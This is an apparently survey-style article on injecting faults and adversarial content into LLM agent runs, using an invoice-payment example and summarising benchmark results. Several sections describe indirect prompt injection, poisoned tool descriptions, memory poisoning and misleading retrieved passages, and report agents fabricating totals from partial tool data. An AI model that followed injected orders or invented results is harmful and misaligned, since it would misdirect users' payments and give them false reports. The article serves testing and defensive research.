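# Injecting faults and adversarial content at each step of an AI agent's run

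## Agent runs, faults and the ideas borrowed from software testing

Fault injection means deliberately putting a known fault into a working system and observing the result. Engineers began doing this to computer hardware in the 1970s and later extended it to software. Researchers now do it to AI agents. They alter one thing that an agent reads during a task, such as a web page or a message from another agent, and compare the run with a clean run of the same task, in which they altered nothing. Agents suit the method because they work in many steps, each building on earlier ones, and the material they read can be wrong or hostile.

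An agent here is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, which are functions it can call to search, read files, send messages or move money. The model receives a task, calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next call, repeating this until it stops. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a task as four things: a description in words, an initial state S₀, a set of tools, and a verifier that compares the state before and after the run and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A run is a sequence of tool calls t₁, t₂, …, tₙ that turns S₀ into a final state. Two runs can make quite different calls and both succeed.

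In a multi-agent system, several such agents, usually with different jobs, work on one task by exchanging messages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Messages Go Wrong* that this creates a dependency that matters for testing, since a request, tool result or piece of evidence from one agent may become the input to a later step.

A run's trajectory is the ordered record of every model output, tool call, tool result and message. A step is an entry in that record at which an agent acts or receives content. The AI company Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its run by reporting a successful booking even though the airline's database holds no reservation. A tester needs the outcome to determine whether the run went wrong and the trajectory to help find where.

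### The invoice example

Suppose a user asks a system of three agents to check a supplier's invoice and pay it. A coordinator makes the plan, a researcher gathers the facts and a payer has access to the bank account.

| Step | Agent | What happens | Content a tester can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Plans the work | – |
| 2 | Researcher | Reads the supplier's web page | The page |
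| 3 | Researcher | Reads the invoice file | The file |
| 4 | Researcher | Sends a summary to the payer | The message |
| 5 | Payer | Looks up the supplier's bank details in an address book | The address book entry |
| 6 | Payer | Pays and reports to the user | – |

The correct outcome is one payment of the right amount to the supplier's account. An injection point is a step and channel where the tester can alter content, and the content delivered at steps 2 to 5 provides four of them. The tester does not alter step 1, much as Zhou and colleagues exclude the first dispatch of a task from their experiments, because a fault there can stop the joint work from starting.

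Step 4 differs from the other three injection points because the researcher agent writes the summary, while the web page, the invoice and the address book come from outside the agents. A wrong amount in the summary may come from a tester who changed the message on its way to the payer, or from something the researcher read one or two steps earlier.

### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary developed over more than two decades, starting with a joint committee in 1980. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the 2004 version in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which gives separate meanings to three words that people tend to use interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of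 an error.

Suppose a clerk mistyped a digit of the supplier's account number in the address book. The wrong digit is a fault, and it stays dormant until a run looks up the supplier. When the payer looks it up, the wrong account number enters its context (the text the model uses to produce its next output), and the system now contains an error. A failure occurs if the money goes to the wrong account.

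Many errors never reach the final output, an effect called masking. Avižienis and colleagues give several reasons: the system may have redundancy, by design or by accident; the service may never need the faulty part of the state; or later activity may overwrite it. For example, a wrong price on the supplier's web page does no harm if the payer takes the amount from the invoice. In a silent failure, by contrast, the run ends wrongly although nothing raised an error or a warning when the fault occurred.

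A component fails when an error reaches the service it delivers, and that failure is an external fault for whatever depends on the component. If a researcher sends the payer a wrong summary, the researcher has failed, and the summary is an external fault for the payer. Where the fault lies therefore depends on which system we mean.

Attacks fit into the same chain. An external fault can harm a system only if the system has a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that lets the external one in. In their terms, "a malicious external fault is an attack". Du and Mathur built a method of security testing on this idea. They treated an attacker's change to a program's environment as a fault and the resulting security breach as a failure to tolerate it, and they injected such faults to test for breaches. The same apparatus can therefore inject a typing mistake into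 the address book or a hostile sentence into the supplier's web page, but the two cases need different statistics, as explained later.

### Fault injection, chaos engineering and mutation testing

The first fault injection experiments did little more than short connections on circuit boards. By 1997, when Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer reviewed the field in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, engineers were forcing voltages onto the pins of chips and bombarding processors with heavy ions. One Swedish rig held two processors in a vacuum chamber and exposed only one to the radiation, using the other as the reference, as the clean run is used in agent testing. Software methods are cheaper. A tester can change the program at compile time, before it runs, or use a trigger such as a timer or a particular instruction to change memory or registers at runtime. Altering a tool result in the middle of an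 agent's task is a runtime injection. Hsueh and colleagues also pointed out that fault injection reveals the effects of the faults someone chose to emulate but cannot supply measures such as the mean time between failures. The same limit applies to agent testing. An experiment on step 4 can show what the payer does with a wrong summary, but not how often researchers write one.

Chaos engineering moved the practice into live services. Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a tool that disables the company's production servers at random during the working day, and compared it to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday to check that you can still change it. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned the practice into an experimental procedure. The engineer picks a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, predicts that it will stay the same in a control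 group and an experimental group, introduces a realistic disturbance into the experimental group only, and looks for a difference. Netflix's main measure is the number of video streams that users start each second. To test whether the service that remembers a viewer's place in a film is dispensable, its engineers could fail every request to that service for a small group of users and check whether they still start streams at the same rate as other users. The engineers would also monitor processor load, but the hypothesis is about what users experience.

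Agent researchers have adopted chaos engineering's fault injection more readily than its practice of experimenting in production. Gupta injects timeouts, rate limits, truncated responses and changed data formats into tool results in simulated domains such as travel booking. In the doctoral research plan *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, Owotogbe (2025) proposes to isolate the failures in sandboxes. Basiri and colleagues argue for experimenting in production because no test environment fully reproduces it. Their argument is fair for agents too, but a company seems unlikely to run such experiments with an agent that can pay invoices.

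Mutation testing has a different target: it tests the tests. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace it to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton and to a few papers from the late 1970s. The tester starts with a program that passes its test suite, makes a copy with one small change, such as an "and" turned into an "or", and runs the suite again. The altered copy is a mutant, and the rule that produced it is an operator. If any test now gives a different result, the suite has killed the mutant; otherwise the mutant survives. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them, and no general procedure can pick out all of these equivalent mutants. The mutation score leaves them out:

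mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 72 of the other 90, the mutation score is 72/90, or 0.8. The same calculation can grade the checks around an agent workflow.

The case that such tiny changes reveal anything about real bugs rests on two assumptions. The first, from Budd, DeMillo and colleagues in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, is that the programmer is competent and understands the task, so a wrong program is at least close to right. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, as DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) described in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. The coupling effect has decent experimental support. Jia and Harman report a study by Jeff Offutt in which test data that killed single-change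 mutants also killed over 99 percent of mutants with two or three changes, although the study covered only three programs.

Neither assumption necessarily holds for agents. Someone who writes a web page to divert a payment is acting deliberately, unlike a competent programmer who makes a small mistake, and the page need not resemble the correct one. Winter (2023) notes that even ordinary software fault injection has no established coupling hypothesis, so a test suite that catches every small distortion of the invoice may still miss a well-written false statement.

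### When a fault shows

A fault can sit in a system for years without anyone noticing. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, gave a way to estimate how likely that is, and the name stands for propagation, infection and execution. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, state the underlying conditions in the order in which they must occur:

1. Execution: the input makes the program run the faulty code.
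2. Infection: the program's data are wrong immediately afterwards.
3. Propagation: the wrong data affect the output.

A failure occurs if and only if all three conditions hold, and the tester estimates the probability of each with a separate experiment. For execution, the tester runs the program on random inputs and counts how many reach a given line. For infection, the tester mutates the line and compares the data just after it with the data from the original program at the same point. If 345 of 1,000 executions differ, the estimate is 0.345. For propagation, the tester halts the program just after the line, overwrites a variable with a random value and lets the program continue. If the output changes 3 times in 10, the estimate is 0.3.

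So running every line of a program is not enough to find its faults. Voas and Miller add that operations which turn many possible inputs into few possible outputs, such as taking the remainder after division by a small number, tend to hide errors. Summarizing also turns many possible inputs into fewer outputs. A wrong telephone number on the supplier's page will probably disappear when the researcher summarizes everything in a few lines, but a wrong account number at step 5 goes straight to the bank.

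The counterparts for agents are exposure (the altered content was delivered and entered the agent's context), adoption (the agent acted on it or treated it as true) and propagation (the effect spread to later steps and the final output). The fit between infection and adoption is loose. Altered text changes the agent's context the moment it arrives, so in a literal sense infection is automatic, and the interesting question is whether the agent then relies on the text. With that caveat, the chance that an injection leads to a wrong outcome by way of adoption is

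P(exposure) × P(adoption, given exposure) × P(wrong outcome, given adoption)

Suppose the invoice file contains a falsified amount in 100 hypothetical runs. The researcher opens the file in 90 runs and puts the false amount into its summary in 30 of those, and the payer pays it in 12 of those 30. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.9 × 0.33 × 0.4, or about 0.12. Another system could have the same 12 percent rate if it adopted the false amount every time but caught most of the bad payments at the end, and its owners would need to fix something different. The product also leaves out failures in which an agent distrusts the falsified file and abandons a legitimate payment, because the supplier goes unpaid without the agent ever adopting the false amount.

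### What changes with agents

Classical propagation analysis compares the trace of a faulted run with that of a fault-free "golden run" and counts any deviation as the effect of the fault. Winter warns that this produces spurious results when the program is not deterministic, and LLM agents seldom are. In Gupta's travel tasks without tool faults, one type of agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs, but both of two identical attempts succeeded in only 75% of cases. If the two figures describe the same runs, every failed attempt was paired with a successful one. Gupta's task set was small and the two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old, but a single pair of runs would be weak evidence with a better model too. The tester has to repeat both the clean and the faulted run and compare rates.

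Natural language makes faults harder to notice. Conventional network protocols use checksums, timers and retransmission, which catch many damaged or missing messages. But a summary that has lost its second half can still be good English. When Zhou and colleagues injected such partial messages, 76.2% of the task failures with complete detection records showed no immediate sign of trouble.

The agent also chooses its own steps, so a step in a trajectory does not exist until the agent takes it, whereas a line of code has a fixed place in the program. A researcher agent that finishes early, for example, may never open the supplier's web page. Zhou and colleagues therefore check whether each scheduled fault reached its target. They exclude those that did not from the later analysis, because otherwise an agent that skipped the poisoned page would look robust.

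Chaos engineers sample from events that might plausibly occur, so an average over those events is informative. The average is less informative when an attacker causes the faults, because an attacker chooses where to inject them. Suppose that altered content at the four injection points leads to a wrong payment in 2%, 2%, 0% and 40% of runs. The average is 11%, but an attacker who can write to the address book can cause a wrong payment in 40% of runs. The risk therefore depends heavily on which content an attacker can change. The address book belongs to the company, while the supplier's web page belongs to someone else, and an attacker without access to the company's records is limited to 2%.

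## Types of fault and adversarial content to inject

After picking an injection point, a tester then chooses what to change, through which channel, for how long, and whether to inject one fault or several. As in mutation testing, the rule for the change is called the operator, for example "replace the amount with a different amount". The payload is the content injected in a particular run, such as €8,400 in place of €4,800.

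### What changes

Most of the operators for accidental faults come from older tests of networks and programs. The adversarial ones have older relatives too.

| Type | Operator | Older relative | What it tests | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Lost | Packet loss in network emulators such as NetEm | Whether the agent waits, asks or guesses | The researcher's summary never reaches the payer |
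| Delivery | Late | Network delay | Whether the agent retries sensibly | The address book takes two minutes to answer |
| Delivery | Repeated | Packet duplication | Whether the agent acts twice | The payer receives the same summary twice |
| Delivery | Refused | Failed requests between services, as at Netflix | Whether the agent finds another route or reports the problem | The address book returns "permission denied" |
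| Content | Missing field | A transfer that breaks off early | Whether the agent notices a gap | The invoice file lacks the page with the discount |
| Content | Wrong value | A random value written over a variable | Whether the agent compares figures | The total is €8,400, but the items add up to €4,800 |
| Content | Stale record | Replay of an old message | Whether the agent checks dates | The address book returns an account the supplier closed last year |
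| Adversarial | False statement | Byzantine fault | Whether the agent verifies a plausible claim | The supplier's page gives a fraudster's account as the supplier's own |
| Adversarial | Injected instruction | Du and Mathur's changes to a program's environment | Whether the agent takes orders from what it reads | Text in the invoice file directs the agent to pay another account |

In distributed computing, a component with a Byzantine fault may send anything, including different falsehoods to different recipients. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) applies this idea to groups of LLM agents. The last two rows of the table list adversarial content, which someone writes to make the agent act against its user's interest. Security researchers call the instruction an indirect prompt injection because it reaches the agent through material it reads during the task rather than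 from the user.

A wrong account number is a content fault if a clerk mistyped it and a false statement if a fraudster chose it. The agent may see much the same text either way, but the tester picks the payload differently.

Each operator also needs finer rules for what to change and by how much. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) places a program called MCP-Injector between an agent and its tools. The program can replace random characters, substitute whole words or change the type of a value, for instance from text to a number. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) changes numbers by 20 to 60 percent, drops an item from a list or replaces a field, so that the result keeps its normal shape. The size of the change probably matters a good deal, since a total 60 percent too high is easier to doubt than one 2 percent too high.

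An injected fault should change the content the agent reads, not the network underneath. When Zhou and colleagues duplicated network packets, no duplicate messages reached the agents, but retried requests consistently produced them.

### Channels

Most experiments test an agent by altering the tool results it reads. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can also inject faults into model calls and messages between agents, with memory and workflow faults planned. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds guardrails, the checks that screen what goes into or out of an agent, to this list.

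Altering a model response means editing what the model wrote before the rest of the system uses it, much as older fault-injection tools changed a processor's registers while a program ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) does this by putting a wrong but correctly formatted value into a tool call and comparing the run with a clean run of the same task. If a tester changes the amount in a bank transfer call from €4,800 to €8,400, the model has made no mistake, so the experiment tests the checks that come after the model's response.

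AutoInject, from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), corrupts a set share of an agent's messages and a set share of the lines in each. By default, it corrupts 20% of the lines in every message. An older, related tool, Gremlin, disturbs the traffic between the services that make up a web application. AutoInject's method controls the number of errors, which instructing a model to play a careless colleague would not guarantee. In a five-line summary from the researcher, the default would corrupt one line, perhaps the due date, and test whether the payer checks it against the invoice.

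Memory here means notes that an agent keeps from one session to the next. Older fault injectors corrupted a computer's memory, but a false note is readable and the agent may consult it many times. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, warn that a single hostile entry can influence an agent for a long time. *MemSecBench* (2026) gives the example of a routine task, taking on a new supplier, in which a bad rule stays in memory and causes an error later unless the user has the agent remove it. In the invoice example, a note that the supplier has changed banks could misdirect a payment months after the session that stored it. Injecting such a note tests whether the agent checks where a remembered fact came from.

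The workflow definition determines which agents run, in what order and with which tools. Operators that change this definition, for example by deleting the address book lookup, derive from mutation testing. They test the checks around the workflow, which a later section covers.

### How long a fault lasts

Iannillo and colleagues take three kinds of fault persistence from classical dependability research and turn each into an injection schedule. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone repairs the cause, so the injector fires it on every matching call once it has started. A transient fault soon clears by itself, so the injector fires it on a single call and then resets. An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts, so the injector keeps it armed for a random number of calls and fires it on each with a set probability. They take the mix of faults from bug reports from public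 software projects.

The right response to a fault depends on how long the fault lasts. If the address book times out once, the payer should try again. If the company has shut the address book down, retrying won't help, so the payer should look elsewhere or tell the user. An address book that fails every few minutes tests whether the payer can tell a temporary fault from a permanent one.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, crossed persistence with visibility in a test of nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An explicit fault came with an error message, while an implicit one looked like a valid result. They counted a recovery if the agent retried a transient fault, found another route around a permanent one, or gave up when no route existed. Even with a prompt that warned of tool failures, the average recovery rates varied widely:

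| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Implicit | 28% | 18% |

### One fault or several

Injecting one fault per run makes the result easy to interpret, because any consistent difference from the clean runs must come from that fault, but real runs can have more than one. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) samples faults at every eligible tool step at an intensity λ between 0 and 0.5. If λ is the chance of a fault at each step and the steps are independent, a run with n such steps contains at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is 34% for λ = 0.1 and four steps. This probability rises with n, so longer tasks look more fragile even if the agent handles each step equally well.

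Some failures occur only when faults combine, so tests that inject one fault at a time would miss them. A false account number on the supplier's page does no harm while the payer relies on the address book, and an address book outage alone only delays the payment. If both happen, the payer may use the false number. FATE, an older tool for distributed software, explored combinations of failures. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an adversarial version, in which several memory entries are each plausible alone but cause harm when the agent retrieves them together.

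### Why a readable fault differs from a crash

A crash produces an error message or no response, and either the agent or the software around it can react. A wrong value in the right format doesn't trigger a timeout or retry. Unless a later check catches it, only the agent's own judgement can prevent the value from being used, for example in a payment.

Kraishan compared explicit errors with plausible wrong values, using six models on 24 multi-step tasks. The agents treated the tool result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked properly, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detected wrong values.

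Different faults tend to occur at different points in a run, which could explain part of the difference in their effects. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) ruled this out by varying only the payload and keeping the injection point, tool and persistence fixed. The four models tested gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result and 16.0% when it refused access. In one run of the wider study, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750.

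In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once. Instructing the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication after refusals but not with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, perhaps because agents that hadn't noticed the gap didn't realize they were inventing anything.

Crashes can change the outcome of a run more than wrong values do, however. In Kraishan's experiment, two clean runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Removing a tool cut agreement with a clean run to 39.9%, while wrong values left it at 60.4%, within the normal variation. But this measure covers only the state of the environment, and a wrong value that an agent reads can make its report wrong without changing anything else. Testers who inject wrong values therefore have to check what the agent tells the user as well as what it did.

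### AgentCheck's twelve faults

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) combines both sorts of fault and a set of attacks in one test suite. The program records a clean run with every tool response, then replays it with one response changed. It has twelve fault types in three families, with ten scenarios each. The table shows how many scenarios each agent passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice, once with ordinary tool calling and once with ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions.

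| Fault | To pass, the agent must | Gemini | Gemini, ReAct | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool execution** | | | | | | |
| Timeout | Admit that the result is missing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| API error | Report the error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Permission denied | Report the refusal | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Renamed field | Notice the mismatch | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
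| **Data quality** | | | | | | |
| Stale data | Say that the data may be out of date | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Contradiction | Mention the conflict | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Answer to another question | Notice that it is off topic | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Empty result | Treat it as missing data, not as a "no" | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Security** | | | | | | |
| Injected instruction | Ignore it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
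| Poisoned tool description | Ignore the hidden order | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| False claim | Not pass it on | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Order to send data out | Not contact the attacker's site | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| **Total of 120** | | 96 | 96 | 105 | 77 | 89 |

The agents passed 92% of both the tool execution and the security scenarios, but under 48% of the data quality scenarios. In one of the stale data scenarios, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents gave it as current, although the tool's response included the year.

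Mazumder and Lia then wrapped Llama in software that retries failed calls. Its passes rose from 3 to 10 on both timeouts and refused permissions, but fell from 4 to 3 on stale data. Retrying presumably helped with refused permissions because AgentCheck changes only one response, so the second attempt reaches the real tool. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, refusals are permanent, and agents found the right answer in only 6.6% of the runs with refused permissions.

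Differences of two or three passes in the table mean little, because Llama scored 8 on API errors without retries in the main test and 5 in the retry experiment. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data quality scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings on them as a hypothesis, though the gap between families is large and agrees with the other studies.

### False knowledge and wasted effort

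AgentCheck's agents resisted 49 of 50 false claims. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, where another model wrote the payloads specifically to mislead the agents.

The breadth attacks plant false knowledge. The agent searches for evidence to judge whether a claim is true, and one, three or five of the ten passages it retrieves are false. The drift rate is the share of its verdicts that are wrong, excluding runs in which it declines to judge. Across five agents, the drift rate averaged 40% with one false passage, 56% with three and 58% with five, compared with an error rate of 8% without an attack.

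Depth attacks waste the agent's effort, and they can work even if the agent believes nothing false. For example, an agent might have ten tool calls for a literature review, and the citation database might contain invented papers that cite one another in a loop. Crawler traps, which are sets of web pages that link to one another endlessly, are an older form of the same problem. In the invoice example, the supplier's page could send the researcher around a loop of "updated terms" until it ran out of steps.

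Zhan and colleagues later repeated the tests on five newer models.

| Agent | Drift rate, five false passages of ten | Runs that entered the trap |
|---|---|---|
| **Main experiment** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76% | 96% |
| **Newer models** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 51% |
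| Qwen3.5 397B | 47% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 71% |

Llama's 6% is misleading because it looked up a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8.

Models that resisted one attack did not reliably resist the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate but still entered the trap in 58% of runs. Zhan and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which breadth attacks would succeed and applied it to the depth attacks. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the depth attacks and applied to the breadth attacks scored 0.58.

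Their results do not support the abstract's stronger claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Excluding Llama, the agent with the lowest drift rate in each group had the lowest or second-lowest rate of entering traps. Nine agents are too few to establish a link in either direction, so a tester has to run both attacks.

### Accidental faults in place of an attacker

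Iannillo and colleagues state that their injected faults represent common production problems, "not an intelligent attacker". A tester who uses such faults to judge security misses several things.

One difference between random faults and adversarial content is that an attacker chooses the content to achieve a goal. An operator that replaces random characters in the supplier's account number will usually produce a number that belongs to nobody, and the bank will reject many of these because account numbers often contain check digits. A fraudster supplies a valid account. A system could therefore lose no money in the random test even though a simple fraud would defeat it.

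An attacker can also try several versions and keep the best. Zhan and colleagues wrote their false passages in three styles. The drift rate was 55% for a neutral news style, 42% for a formal academic style and 37% for rumour. The average of 45% understates the threat, because the news style worked best against all five agents and an attacker would soon choose it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) optimized poisoned content for the memory system that would store it, which made it more effective.

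An attacker can plant the same false information in several sources, which random faults rarely do. If the supplier's web page and the invoice both list the same false bank account, an agent that compares the two before paying will wrongly conclude that the account is correct.

Attack scenarios with fixed wording share part of this weakness. All five agents in AgentCheck ignored all ten injected instructions, but nobody had adapted those instructions to the agents. MCPTox, an earlier benchmark from which Mazumder and Lia took some of their scenarios, reports that poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most susceptible agent.

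Attack tests cannot replace tests of accidental faults either. Of the five agents in AgentCheck, Llama had the best security score and the worst scores in the other two families.

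## Placing a fault at a chosen step

To alter one item of content during a run, a tester needs a program between the sender and the receiver. This interceptor sees each tool result or message after the sender has produced it and before the receiver reads it. It can pass the item on, change it, delay it or drop it. The whole procedure is short:

```
run the task N times, with the interceptor changing nothing
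list the injection points that these clean runs reached
choose a point P and an operator F

repeat N times:
    start the task again
    for each item that passes through the interceptor:
        if the item is at P and the fault has not fired yet:
            deliver F(item)
        else:
            deliver the item unchanged
        log what came in and what went out
    let the run continue to its end
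    check that the receiver got F(item)

compare the runs that passed the check with the clean runs
```

This version injects a transient fault. For a permanent fault, the tester deletes the condition that the fault has not fired yet.

### Step 4 of the invoice example

At step 4, the researcher sends the payer a summary of the invoice. Suppose all 20 of the tester's clean runs reach this message, and the tester chooses it as P. For F, the tester picks a rule that replaces the correct total of €4,800 with €8,400.

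The rule has to allow for variation, because the researcher words its summary differently in each run. A search for "€4,800" finds nothing if the summary gives the total as "4800 euros". If the total appears twice and the rule changes only one instance, the payer receives contradictory totals, which is a different fault. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by having another language model, GPT-5-mini, rewrite the content so that it still reads well. However, such a model may write a different payload each time, whereas a fixed rule always alters the same summary in the same way.

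To confirm delivery, the tester checks that what the payer received contains €8,400 and not €4,800. Zhou and colleagues do this by comparing the original message with the delivered one. In their main experiment, 318 of 16,200 scheduled faults never reached their target, for example because the run ended too early. A tester who excludes such runs must also exclude clean runs that ended before step 4. Otherwise, early failures would remain in the clean group but not in the faulted group, and the fault would look less harmful than it is.

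Suppose the fault reaches the payer in all 20 faulted runs, and the payer wrongly sends €8,400 in 8 of them. If 1 of the 20 clean runs also ends in a wrong payment, the fault has raised the rate of wrong payments from 5% to 40%.

With many different tasks, some will be too hard for the agents even without a fault. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by pairing each faulted run with a clean run of the same task and setup:

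clean-conditional loss = pairs in which the clean run succeeds and the faulted run fails ÷ pairs in which the clean run succeeds

The measured loss can be above zero even when no fault is injected. If an agent completes a task in 80% of attempts, a second clean run will fail in about 20% of the cases where the first succeeded, giving a loss of about 20%. Pairing clean runs with other clean runs measures this baseline.

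### Clean runs through the same interceptor

An interceptor can change a run even when it injects nothing. It adds a little delay, and if it decodes and re-encodes a tool result, it may reorder the fields or garble a currency sign. If only the faulted runs went through the interceptor, the tester would mistake these changes for effects of the fault.

Zhou and colleagues therefore send their clean runs through the same path with an identity operation, which returns its input unchanged. MCP-Injector, from Iannillo and colleagues, has a "null injector" that does the same. For each tool call, MCP-Injector reads the tool's name and arguments, determines whether to inject a fault, forwards the call, sometimes alters the response, and writes a log entry. A random seed fixes the schedule of faults, so a tester can repeat it.

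Very small differences in setup, even in folder names, can change an agent's pass rate. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested software that rewrites error messages before they reach an agent's model. They named the agent's working folders after the software under test, and Korean characters in some of the names broke the agent's file paths. On tasks without an injected fault, the pass rate was 67 percentage points lower with the rewriting on than with it off. After they renamed the folders, the gap was 8 points, which is well within chance for 12 pairs of runs.

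### Where the interceptor sits

Interceptors usually sit at a boundary that the agent already uses, so the tester doesn't have to change how the agent works. *When Agentic Executions Fail*, for example, puts its interceptors in the same places across five systems. Commercial-style toolkits have also adopted the practice. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* documents a plugin that injects tool faults and malformed model output without changing the agent's code.

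AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injects faults one level lower, in the traffic between an agent and its model. Agent systems generally reach their models over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. AgentChaos intercepts this traffic while the agent runs and alters the model's response before the agent's own software receives it. The tool offers 65 fault configurations, and switching a fault on or off takes one line of code. In tests on five agent systems with four models, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by as much as about 50 percentage points.

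The most severe faults in AgentChaos did not do the most harm. Truncated and empty responses spread without warning, and attempts to diagnose a truncation were right only 4.3% of the time. Some system designs withstood faults better than others whichever model they used, but persistent faults cancelled this advantage and caused losses of up to 62.39%. Combinations of content faults caused losses of up to 86.36%. Both figures are presumably relative to the score without faults, since they exceed the largest drop in percentage points.

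Altering a model's response and altering a message in transit can test different things, even if the payer receives the same words. Suppose the payer finds €8,400 surprising and asks the researcher to confirm it. If the tester changed the message in transit, imitating a delivery fault, the researcher still has €4,800 in its own history and will probably correct the payer. If the tester changed the model's response as the researcher was writing the summary, imitating a mistake by the researcher, the researcher's history contains €8,400 as its own statement, and it may well stand by that figure. The disadvantage of working at the HTTP level is that the tester needs some way to recognize which request to the model will produce the summary.

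MAS-FIRE covers both kinds of change and adds a third. It has 15 fault types and three ways to inject them:

- Prompt modification changes an agent's standing instructions or the user's request.
- Response rewriting changes an agent's output on its way to another agent or a tool.
- Routing manipulation leaves the text alone but returns a message to its sender, sends it many times or sends it to the wrong agents.

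A changed prompt doesn't belong to a single step of the trajectory, because the agent may use it at every step. Jia and colleagues tested the faults on three systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code through a fixed sequence of roles, Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends faulty answers back, and Camel has two agents that cooperate to shop on a simulated website. Their robustness score is the number of tasks solved under a fault divided by the number solved without one. The ranges below cover both models.

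| Fault | How they injected it | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | Routing | Over 93% | Not applicable |
| Plan that cannot work | Response | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | Prompt | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Order to trust another agent, plus errors in that agent's output | Prompt and response | 0% | 6–71% |

The range in the last row is wide because DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, unexpectedly scored far higher than GPT-5. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust the agent that writes the answers, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 followed the instruction and scored 6%, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and scored 71%. GPT-5 arguably did what its instructions required, so the result is at least as much about who can write an agent's prompt as about the agent's judgement.

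Each task ran only once under each condition, so ordinary variation between runs also affects these scores. MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3 solved 89% of its tasks when no faults were injected, so a score of 93% may mean that the routing faults had no effect. Camel solved only 33–38% of its tasks without injected faults, so variation between runs could affect its scores more.

### Naming the same step

The tester also has to tell the interceptor where P is, which is harder than it sounds because an agent can take a different route each time. Here are two possible clean runs of the invoice task:

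| Index | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator plans | Coordinator plans |
| 2 | Researcher reads the supplier's page | Researcher reads the supplier's page |
| 3 | Researcher reads the invoice | Researcher reads a second page |
| 4 | Researcher sends the summary | Researcher reads the invoice |
| 5 | Payer looks up the supplier | Researcher sends the summary |
| 6 | Payer pays and reports | Payer looks up the supplier |
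| 7 | – | Payer pays and reports |

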